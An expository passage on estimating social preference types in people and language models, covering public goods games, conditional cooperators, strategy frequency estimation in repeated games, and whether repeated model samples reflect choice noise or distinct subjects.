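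Conte and Moffatt compared three ways of explaining why people depart from these ideals. In a random utility model, like the logit rule above, the noise affects how much a person values each option. In a random behaviour model, people work out the amount they want and then miss it by some error. In a random preference model, a person's degree of selfishness varies from one decision to the next. They fitted five models of these kinds, simulated 10,000 data sets from each, and checked whether the simulations reproduced how often subjects kept exactly half (27 percent of decisions) and everything (31 percent).

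| Noise model | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Reproduces both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | 44% | 38% | 18% | no |
| Random behaviour | 52% | 46% | 2% | no |
| Random behaviour, with some choices exactly at the ideal | 51% | 29% | 21% | yes |
| Random preference | 44% | 29% | 27% | no |
| Random preference, in steps of 50 kroner | 48% | 18% | 34% | yes |

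The estimated share of strict egalitarians hardly depends on the noise model, but the libertarian share ranges from 2 to 34 percent across models. Only two of the models pass a check of fit, and they estimate the libertarian share at 21 and 34 percent. Almost all of these subjects made just two decisions each, compared with 117 per session in Zurich. With so few choices per subject, each subject's assigned type depends heavily on the assumed noise.

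## Conditional cooperators and free riders, in people and in language models

In the menus described so far, one person decides how to divide the money. In a group, how much someone is willing to give often depends on what the others give, so economists also classify people by how they respond to other people's cooperation. Their main tool is the public goods game. Researchers have also used this game and its two-player relative, the prisoner's dilemma, to classify language models.

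### The public goods game

In the version used by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A player therefore earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

If nobody contributes, each player earns 20. If everybody contributes everything, contributions total 80 and each player earns 32. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others earn 24 each. Each contributed token lowers its owner's earnings by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined earnings by 1.2, so a selfish type contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

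A pure efficiency-seeker also contributes all 20 whatever the others do, because each token raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. The inequity-averse type's contribution depends on what the others contribute. All four players receive the same amount from the project, so any gap in their earnings comes from a gap in their contributions. Suppose the other three all contribute the same amount and the chooser has contributed less. One more token costs the chooser 0.6 and narrows the gap with each of the others by 1. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups averages the gaps, so narrowing them is worth β to the chooser, who will match the others exactly if β is above 0.6. The chooser never contributes more than the others, because that would cost money and leave the chooser earning less than they do.

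A maximin chooser also matches the others' contributions. As long as the others have contributed more, they earn the least, and each token the chooser adds raises their earnings by 0.4.

It is much easier to identify a player's type from a list of what the player would contribute at every level of the others' contributions than from a single contribution of 10 tokens. The selfish type would contribute 0 at every level, the efficiency-seeker would contribute 20 at every level, and the inequity-averse type would contribute more as the others contribute more.

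### Asking for the whole schedule

Fischbacher and colleagues obtained such lists from 44 students in Zurich with the strategy method, in which subjects state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would give for each average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20.

Either decision could affect a student's pay. In every group, a die roll picked one student whose table would apply, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6. If the fourth student's table listed 5 for that average, the group's total was 23 and the fourth student earned 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2 tokens. The fourth student in effect moved last and knew the average, so contributing could not encourage the others to give. The students played only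 once, so reputation was not a concern.

Thirteen students (30 percent) were free riders, who wrote zero in all 21 rows. Twenty-two (50 percent) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Four of these matched the others' average exactly, but most gave somewhat less, and only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above that average. Six students (14 percent) had hump-shaped schedules, which rose until the others averaged about 10 and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. No student wrote 20 in every row, as a pure efficiency-seeker would. No separate efficiency-seeking type appeared in the Swiss dictator experiments either.

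The tendency to give slightly less than others may explain why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, group members who start by giving 10 tokens each will give only 1.3 each by the tenth round, even with no free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to this preference for imperfect matching.

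### From schedules to types

Many later studies sort schedules by similar rules. A schedule counts as free riding only if every entry is zero. It counts as conditional cooperation if the rank correlation between the others' average contribution and the subject's own is positive and statistically significant. Researchers identify hump-shaped schedules by eye and put the rest in a residual group.

A rank correlation doesn't measure how much people give. Someone who gives nothing when the others average 10 or less, and one token when they average more, has a correlation of 0.87. The rules therefore classify this person as a conditional cooperator, although the other players would hardly notice the difference from a free rider.

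Borderline cases like this matter because people rarely submit the same schedule. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, report that 551 participants in earlier experiments produced 397 different schedules, 381 of which were submitted by only one person. Only two schedules, always giving nothing and exactly matching the others' average, were submitted by more than a handful of people. In 2019, Fallucchi and co-authors had therefore used a clustering algorithm to group the schedules by similarity. It found five clusters, centred roughly on giving nothing, giving half the others' average, matching the average, always giving 10 and always giving 20. Clustering on the amounts would group the person who gives at most one token with those who give nothing.

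Bardsley and Moffatt (2005), in *The Experimetrics of Public Goods*, fitted a finite mixture model to contributions instead, allowing for two kinds of error. The first is a normally distributed error in the amount a subject gives, which can make a selfish subject look mildly generous because nobody can contribute less than zero. If the subject aims for zero and the error has a standard deviation of 4 tokens, negative errors still produce contributions of zero while positive errors produce positive contributions, so the subject gives 1.6 tokens on average. A two-limit Tobit model corrects for this by treating a contribution at either end of the scale as a sign that the intended amount plus the error was at or beyond that end. The second kind of error is a tremble, a small chance that the subject ignores their usual rule.

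Bardsley and Moffatt found that most subjects acted selfishly, a substantial proportion were reciprocal and altruism played only a marginal role. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the shares from this study as 25 percent free riders and 6 percent altruists. Since only a quarter were free riders, the selfish majority presumably also includes people who contributed for selfish reasons.

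Hausladen and colleagues also give shares for the 2019 clustering and for a meta-analysis of studies that used the contribution table:

| Data and method | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues: 44 students, sorted by rules | 50% | 30% | 14% hump-shaped, 7% unclassified |
| Meta-analysis of contribution-table studies | 61.3% | 19.2% | 10.4% hump-shaped, 9.1% unclassified |
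| Clustering of earlier experiments, 551 people | 38.8% strong, 18.9% weak | 25.8% | 16.5% |

In both of the larger data sets, about 60 percent of people are conditional cooperators, even though one of the figures comes from clustering. The shares of free riders differ more, perhaps partly because clustering does not require a zero in every row to classify someone as a free rider.

### Why a rising schedule does not identify a preference

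*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that altruism, pleasure in giving and concern for total welfare all predict the same contribution however much the others give, so a rising schedule excludes these motives. Several explanations remain. An inequity-averse or maximin chooser matches the others because of how the money ends up divided. A reciprocal person gives more because the others have been generous, and might not do so if a computer had set the same contributions at random. Bruhin and colleagues could separate these motives by comparing choices with and without a prior kind act, but the contribution table has no such comparison.

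People may also match others' contributions because they misunderstand the game. Someone who doesn't see that each token they give costs them 0.6 could just copy the others. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs so that giving nothing was no longer the selfish choice. In one of their games, a player earns the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others give nothing, a player who matches them earns £11.60. A player who gives 7 instead earns £13.07 and increases each of the others' earnings by £2.80.

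A subject who matched out of habit would stay at zero. An inequity-averse subject with α = −0.5 would stop at 5, because giving more means falling further behind. Most people who had matched one for one in the standard game kept matching except where it would have left everyone worse off. In those cases, they chose the contribution that earned them the most. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people understood the incentives and were following a social norm. This is strong evidence against confusion in that group, but it included only a quarter of the participants. Hausladen and colleagues say researchers still disagree about how much confusion contributes to cooperation overall.

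Beliefs also complicate matters when the data come from repeated play. The contribution table shows subjects what the others have given, but in a repeated game each player has to guess, and giving can influence what others do next. Suppose the other three players each contribute whatever the rest of their group averaged in the previous round. An extra token costs a selfish player 0.6. In the next round, the others each give a third of a token more, which returns 0.4 to the selfish player. In the round after that, they give two thirds of a token more in total, which returns another 0.27. The two returns add up to more than the original cost, so a selfish player who expects this response will contribute until the game is nearly over.

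In repeated games, a person's contributions also depend on the group they happen to be in, not just on their type. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed groups of five. They estimate that people's contributions followed what their group had given in the previous round almost one for one. A conditional cooperator in a group that gives little would soon be hard to tell from a free rider. Some people may also have no stable rule. Hausladen and colleagues analysed repeated games with 2,938 participants and classify 21.4 percent of them as "Switchers", who keep alternating between cooperating and defecting.

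### Strategy frequencies in repeated games

A researcher could ask a language model to fill in all 21 rows of the contribution table, then fit types to the schedules from many models or prompts. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead had models play repeated games and compared their moves with known strategies, so the problems with repeated play apply to most of what follows.

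The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a recent version by Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, both players earn 30 if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other gets nothing. Over many rounds, a player can follow one of several standard strategies:

- Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore what the partner does.
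- Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim Trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.
- Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its previous move after a payoff of 30 or 37 and changes it after a lower one.

The Strategy Frequency Estimation Method (SFEM), introduced by Dal Bó and Fréchette in 2011, is a finite mixture model in which the types are strategies from such a list. The researcher decides in advance what each type does and estimates the share of each strategy, π, along with an error rate, γ. If subject i follows strategy k, the likelihood of the subject's moves is

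f_k(i) = (1 − γ)^(number of moves that fit k) × γ^(number of moves that do not)

The rest of the estimation works as it does for preference types, and the shares have to sum to one.

Suppose a partner defects in round 3 of a ten-round game and otherwise cooperates. The subject defects in round 4 and cooperates in every other round. The subject's moves fit Tit-for-Tat perfectly. Always Cooperate mispredicts one move, and Grim Trigger mispredicts six because it would have kept defecting after round 4. With an error rate of 5 percent, the moves are 19 times as likely under Tit-for-Tat as under Always Cooperate, and about 47 million times as likely as under Grim Trigger. But if the partner had never defected and the subject had always cooperated, all three strategies would fit equally well, so the game could not distinguish them.

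### Scores that are not shares

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) were among the first to use SFEM on language models, in *Nicer Than Humans*. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded, play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best-fitting strategy changed from Grim Trigger to Always Cooperate once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time. For Llama 3, it was Grim Trigger throughout.

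Fontana and colleagues scored how closely a model's play resembled each strategy in each game, from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over games. They note that the scores need not sum to one. The scores are useful for ranking the strategies, but they are not frequencies. Grim Trigger and another strategy that prescribes nearly the same moves could both score 0.6, and adding a third similar strategy to the list would not have to lower either score.

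Averaging ordinary SFEM estimates over 100 games would instead give the fraction of games that each strategy fitted best. For a single game, the likelihood is a weighted average of the f_k, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best-fitting strategy. The fractions would sum to one, but they would be fractions of reruns of one model with one prompt, whereas the human studies estimate fractions of people.

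The Grim Trigger label is also weaker than it sounds. Against an opponent that defects half the time, Grim Trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the other 98. Always Defect would differ only in those two rounds, so nearly all the evidence for one label over the other comes from the start of each game. The prompt also told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, so the results show more about how the models pursued a selfish goal than about whether they had one.

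### The same model with different strategy shares

Anwar and Georgalos apply SFEM in its standard form, with shares that sum to one. In their experiment, 180 people each played seven games against GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from OpenAI. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. Some people could not chat with the model, some could chat before the first round of each game, and some could chat before every round. The table shows the estimated shares for GPT-5.2.

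| | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 90.3% | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| Grim Trigger | 7.5% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Always Cooperate | 0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Punish for two rounds, then forgive | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Always Defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounds played after somebody had defected | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

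Anwar and Georgalos do not take the changes in the Grim Trigger share at face value. The share rises from 7.5 to 42.9 percent when people can chat before a game, then disappears when they can chat before every round. In all three conditions, the model almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but the humans played differently. In the two chat conditions, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Until somebody defects, a player following any strategy in the table except Always Defect will cooperate, so the shares for those two conditions rest on a small part of the data.

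Even a defection may not separate the strategies, because Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger both defect for as long as the partner keeps defecting and differ only once the partner returns to cooperation. Without chat, GPT-5.2 often punished until the end of the game, which looks like Grim Trigger, yet the estimates assign 90 percent to Tit-for-Tat. Both results are possible if many of the humans never returned to cooperation. The estimates suggest this, since they classify 40 percent of the participants without chat under Always Defect and another 40 percent under Grim Trigger. An earlier model, GPT-4, was easier to characterise because it always defected after the other player had defected once, as Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*.

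The obvious remedy is to choose the partner's moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes games against opponents that follow a fixed rule, so that every model meets the same opponent. An opponent that defects once early on and cooperates from then on would distinguish Tit-for-Tat from Grim Trigger, and any early defection would distinguish either from Always Cooperate.

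### Free riding among reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game to compare reasoning models with conventional ones. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Members of one group also received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one.

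If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it loses more by contributing than in the Zurich game. In the group with sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if no one contributes.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
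| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

The first four are the conventional models. They never contributed 5 tokens or less, while o1-mini and o1-preview did so in more than half of their decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call contributions this low free riding. Their percentages are shares of decisions rather than agents, since o1-preview's 51.4 percent matches 54 of the 105 decisions in its single run but no whole number of its seven agents. The figures therefore don't show whether some agents contributed little in every round or all of them did so occasionally.

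They also don't show what these agents would have done in a more generous group. Each agent played against six copies of the same model, and contributions in a group of imperfect conditional cooperators can fall towards zero, which is where free riders start. Some of the text suggests real free riding. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens and concluded that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the researchers selected this example, and a contribution table would test for free riding directly.

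The evidence that reasoning itself causes the free riding is mixed. The conventional and reasoning models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Comparing o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort is cleaner, and its average contribution rises with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. The highest setting and o1-preview each had only one run, so their figures are uncertain. GPT-5.2 also reasons before answering, and it cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma, but that game gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Defecting against a Grim Trigger partner gains 7 points at once but loses 13 in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average.

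In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) varied the cost of contributing, which makes a public goods game more like a set of menus at different prices. In each of ten rounds, three agents running the same model each chose whether to contribute 10 tokens or keep them. With a multiplier of 1.1, contributing costs the agent a net 6.33 tokens and gives each of the other two 3.67. With a multiplier of 2.9, it costs 0.33 and gives each of them 9.67. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all contributed more often when the multiplier was higher.

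A positive weight on others' payoffs would produce this pattern, but so would selfishness with low choice precision. Under the logit rule, a selfish agent that loses only 0.33 tokens by contributing will contribute almost half the time unless its choices are very precise. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to estimate precision together with the weights, as the dictator-game studies do, but Huynh and colleagues report only cooperation rates.

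### Classifiers trained on artificial players

Huynh and colleagues used supervised learning to classify strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. They simulated players that followed Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay Lose-Shift, some with a 5 percent error rate, and trained several classifiers to recognise the strategy from the moves. The best classifier, a long short-term memory network (a neural network designed for sequences), correctly identified about 94 percent of the noisy players. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it assigned a probability above 0.9 to one strategy.

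For GPT-4o, Win-Stay Lose-Shift had the largest share at 34.1 percent, followed by Always Cooperate at 26.4 percent, while Always Defect had 10.2 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share for Win-Stay Lose-Shift was 46.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was split mainly between Always Cooperate (31.7 percent) and Win-Stay Lose-Shift (29.6 percent), and Mistral Large was spread fairly evenly over all four strategies.

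The 94 percent accuracy applies only to players that follow one of the four strategies. A language model may follow none of them, and the classifier has no category for that. Grim Trigger, which fitted Llama 3 best in the 2024 study, is not one of the four. Dropping the games with probabilities below 0.9 removes some poor fits, but a classifier can still give one strategy a high probability when the player is unlike any in its training data, just as a mixture model can give a coin-tosser a high probability of being an efficiency-seeker.

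The shares also depend on how the researchers counted the strategies. When a game fitted several strategies, they used additional rules to give it all the matching labels, then counted each label separately. Suppose six of ten games consist entirely of mutual cooperation and the other four fit only Always Defect. Each cooperative game gets three labels, for Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Always Defect then has 4 of the 22 labels, or 18 percent, although it describes 40 percent of the games. A low share for Always Defect may therefore mean only that many of the other games fitted several strategies.

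The shares also changed with the language of the prompt. Always Defect was most common when the models played in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, although the rules and payoffs were the same in every language. By default, the researchers' software prompts each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, so some of the variety within a model may come from these instructions.

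## Repeated draws from one prompt: choice noise or many subjects

A researcher can send a language model the same prompt 100 times and get different answers. In a study of people, 100 answers would usually come from 100 subjects, and some of the differences would reflect what those people want. Whether we can interpret repeated draws from a model the same way depends on how the model produces its answers.

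### Why sampling a token is a logit choice

Suppose the model has to answer with a single letter, A or B. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then samples one token by the softmax rule. With u for a token's logit and T for the sampling temperature, token i comes up with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i / T) / [exp(u_1 / T) + exp(u_2 / T) + …]

This is the logit rule again, with logits in place of utilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling this way is exactly equivalent to adding a random shock to the value of each option and taking the option with the highest total. The total for token i is

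u_i + T × e_i

where the shocks e_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The proof works out how often token i has the highest total:

1. Hold token i's shock at some value e. Token j then loses to token i if its own shock is below e + (u_i − u_j)/T, which has probability exp(−exp(−e) × exp((u_j − u_i)/T)).
2. Multiply these probabilities over all the other tokens, and then by the density of e, which is exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)). The last factor is what step 1 gives when j = i, so the product now covers the whole vocabulary. It equals exp(−e) × exp(−K × exp(−e)), where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/T) over all tokens.
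3. Integrate over e. Substituting t = exp(−e) leaves the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K, and 1/K is the softmax probability.

Computer scientists call the same identity the Gumbel-max trick and use it to draw samples, as in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024).

If each logit equals κ times the option's utility, plus a constant, choice precision is κ/T, where T is the sampling temperature. If option A's logit exceeds option B's by 2 and all other tokens are ignored, the model picks A in 88 percent of draws at a temperature of 1, 73 percent at 2 and 98 percent at 0.5.

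The proof holds for any logits, so it doesn't show that a model has preferences. It would also hold for a model that always favoured the first option listed. To count as utilities, the logits have to depend on the payoffs and not on irrelevant features of the prompt, and only an experiment can establish that.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran such an experiment on twelve models in June 2026. Seven have published weights: Gemma 2 (9B), Gemma 4 (31B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Ministral 3 (8B) and Qwen 3 (8B and 14B). The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most menus offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with one letter and no reasoning. The researchers could read the logits of the seven open models directly. For the other five,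 they estimated risk attitudes from 20 repeated draws per menu.

The table gives the range of scores on six tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes into another | 1.000 for all |
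| Transitivity | Prefer A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | Choose equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |

Ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3 on reflexivity, because they strongly favoured one position on the menu. Position matters most when the options are close in value. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the open models never stuck to the same position if one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They stuck to it in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. If a researcher shows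 half the simulated subjects one order and the other half the reverse, a mixture model could therefore find two "types" that reflect only the order of the options.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster used the utility function

return − r × (return² + standard deviation²)

where a positive r means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive r, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Consider a choice between a 10 percent return with a standard deviation of 20 and a 14 percent return with a standard deviation of 35. The cut-off is r = 0.0043, so the Qwen model should lean towards the riskier portfolio and Ministral towards the safer one.

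Some of these estimates of r depend heavily on the prompt's wording, so they describe the model together with a particular prompt. Putting the same menus in a more compact format lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a bigger change than the difference between the most and least risk-averse of the twelve models. The estimate for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

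None of this measures social preferences, but the same method would work on dictator menus. On menus where the chooser is ahead in both allocations, the difference between the two logits should rise by κ(1 − β) for each extra unit of own payoff and by κβ for each extra unit of the other's. Dividing the second slope by the sum of the two gives β, because κ cancels.

### What raising the temperature does

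Every draw from a prompt starts from the same logits, and so from the same α and β. In the formula, temperature only scales the differences between options. A model with inequity-averse weights that faces (400, 400) or (400, 750) chooses the equal allocation in more than half of the draws that name one of the two, at any temperature. A higher temperature brings that rate closer to one half and makes the model more likely to produce something that isn't an answer. It never creates a group of draws in which the model reliably chooses (400, 750), as an efficiency-seeker would.

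Changing a model's preference requires changing its logits. Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards r = 0.0001 and another towards r = 0.0045. On new menus, they estimated r at 0.00009 for the first copy and 0.0046 for the second.

Experiments at different temperatures fit this account. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries at six temperatures from 0 to 1. The rankings at each of the other temperatures had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with those at a temperature of 1. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked the same model to rate people's abilities from sentences containing "even" or "only". At a temperature of 1, it gave every "only" sentence the top rating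 in all 20 draws, while human ratings varied. Raising the temperature to as high as 2 on some items changed little. They conclude that runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgment, whereas people differ in how they interpret a sentence.

At a given temperature, a model's answers vary less the further its top logit is ahead of the rest. In a word-association task at a temperature of 2, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) measured variability at 33.8 for a Mistral model, 27.5 for a Llama model and 2.6 for a Qwen model, compared with 38.4 for people. Among more recent models, *CogGym* (2026) found that repeated draws at a temperature of 1 reproduced 72 percent of human variability with GPT-5.2 but 10 percent with Claude Opus.

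With some models, a researcher can raise the temperature until the spread of answers looks human. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, call variation across runs "loosely analogous to human heterogeneity". In simulations of business decisions such as how much stock to order, they found that higher temperatures generally brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. This is useful for someone who needs a realistic spread of orders. But two populations, whether of people or of language models, can produce the same distribution of answers even if they contain completely different types.

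### Why one answer per subject is not enough

Suppose 1,000 subjects each make one choice on the same menu, and half of them give. Perhaps every subject gives with probability 0.5, or perhaps half the subjects always give and the rest never do. With π for the share of the first type, any combination that satisfies

π × p_1 + (1 − π) × p_2 = 0.5

fits the data equally well, as *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) points out. Adding subjects doesn't help, because it only measures the 0.5 more precisely.

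Two choices per subject are still too few to identify the mixture. If half the subjects give with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, then 41 percent never give, 18 percent give once and 41 percent give twice. A population in which 60 percent give with probability 0.17 and 40 percent with probability 0.99 produces the same percentages. A third choice separates the two populations, since 36.5 percent of the first and 39.1 percent of the second would give all three times.

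A model with two types needs at least three choices per subject because it has three unknowns, one share and two probabilities. If each subject chooses N times, the number of gifts can be anything from 0 to N, and the frequencies of these counts must sum to one, which leaves N independent frequencies. In general, m types require at least 2m − 1 choices per subject, and Blischke proved in 1964 that this many is also sufficient, according to *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015). Three types therefore need five choices on menus of this kind, and far more in practice, because the proof assumes that the researcher knows the frequencies exactly.

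One choice per subject can still identify two types if the menus differ across subjects and together cover at least seven prices, according to a result by Follmann and Lambert. The method relies on the slight difference in shape between a blend of two logit curves and a single curve. If the logit formula is even a little wrong, the error could be mistaken for a second type.

### A study with 100 answers per game

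In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected data that cannot settle whether variation across repeated draws is choice noise or differences between subjects. They had four models play the dictator game, both roles of the ultimatum game, a public goods game and a game about risk. Each model made one decision at a time until there were 100 valid answers for each of these five scenarios. To compare the spread of the answers, they divided the standard deviation by the length of the scale and averaged over the scenarios.

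| | Sampling temperature | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 0.218 |
| Humans | – | 0.231 |

GPT-4o gave away exactly half in the dictator game every time, and it was willing to accept $1 in the ultimatum game in all 100 runs. Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's. Wang and colleagues take the two small models' more varied answers to suggest that their preferences are more heterogeneous.

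Low choice precision would explain the spread just as well. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 (8B) had the lowest κ of the twelve models, 0.039, compared with 0.381 for a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o. After adjusting for the different temperatures, Llama's choice precision would still be about a sixth of GPT-4o's. That experiment was about risk, so the figures may not carry over to the dictator game, but they show that this Llama model's choices can be noisy without the model being a mixture of types.

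Even two peaks in the dictator game, say at giving nothing and giving half, would not prove there are two types. A chooser with β close to one half is nearly indifferent between keeping everything and splitting evenly, so a single set of logits could often produce both answers. To tell noise from types, the researcher needs to know whether a subject who gives on one menu also tends to give on others. These data can't show that, because nothing links a particular dictator-game answer to a particular public-goods answer.

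### A test with ten menus

Suppose instead that each subject faces ten menus and decides whether to give on each. If every subject gives with probability 0.5, independently each time, the number of gifts per subject has mean 5 and variance 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Now suppose that half the subjects give with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9. The mean is still 5. Within each type, the variance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The types average 1 and 9 gifts, each 4 away from the overall mean, which adds 4² = 16 and brings the total variance to 16.9. About 74 percent of these subjects would give at most once or at least nine times, compared with 2 percent if every subject tossed a coin.

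Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use a general formula for this extra variance. With N choices per subject, the variance exceeds its value under independence by the factor

1 + (N − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same subject. In the example, ρ is 0.64 and the factor is 6.76, which turns 2.5 into 16.9. With 100 subjects, chance alone would seldom push the variance above about 3.3. The test would easily detect the two types above, but it would often miss two that give with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, for which the variance is 3.4.

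The benchmark of 2.5 is right only if giving is equally likely on all ten menus. If everyone gives with probability 0.9 on five menus and 0.1 on the other five, the variance is 0.9 when there are no types. Shuffling gives a safer benchmark. For each menu, the researcher randomly reassigns the answers among subjects, then recalculates the variance, and repeats this many times. Only a variance well above the shuffled values is evidence that subjects differ.

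The total number of gifts can also hide types. Suppose five of the menus offer a choice like (400, 400) or (400, 750), and the other five offer a choice like (600, 200) or (380, 380). An efficiency-seeker helps the other person on the first five and an inequity-averse chooser on the second five, so both help five times, although they choose differently on every menu. The variance of the total would not reveal the two types. The researcher would have to compare menus in pairs and notice that subjects who help on one kind tend not to help on the other. A mixture model uses these patterns automatically.

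If a language model answers each menu in a new conversation with the same instructions, any grouping of its answers into "subjects" of ten is arbitrary. Apart from chance, the variance will therefore match the shuffled benchmark, and answers to different menus will be uncorrelated.

Using different prompts as the subjects gives a very different result. Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge whether answers to questions were correct, with ten draws per item. On one of their two sets of items, the correlation between draws on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten draws carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. The draws were correlated because the models judged some items more favourably than others. This is evidence of variation between prompts, but it doesn't establish whether a prompt should count as a subject.

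### When draws are not independent

Answers in the same conversation can be related, because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 model sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and generally did so more often when a conversation kept to one topic. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed the same user messages after altering the model's previous replies. The replies affected the model's later performance, and a comparison that held length constant ruled out shorter conversations as the explanation.

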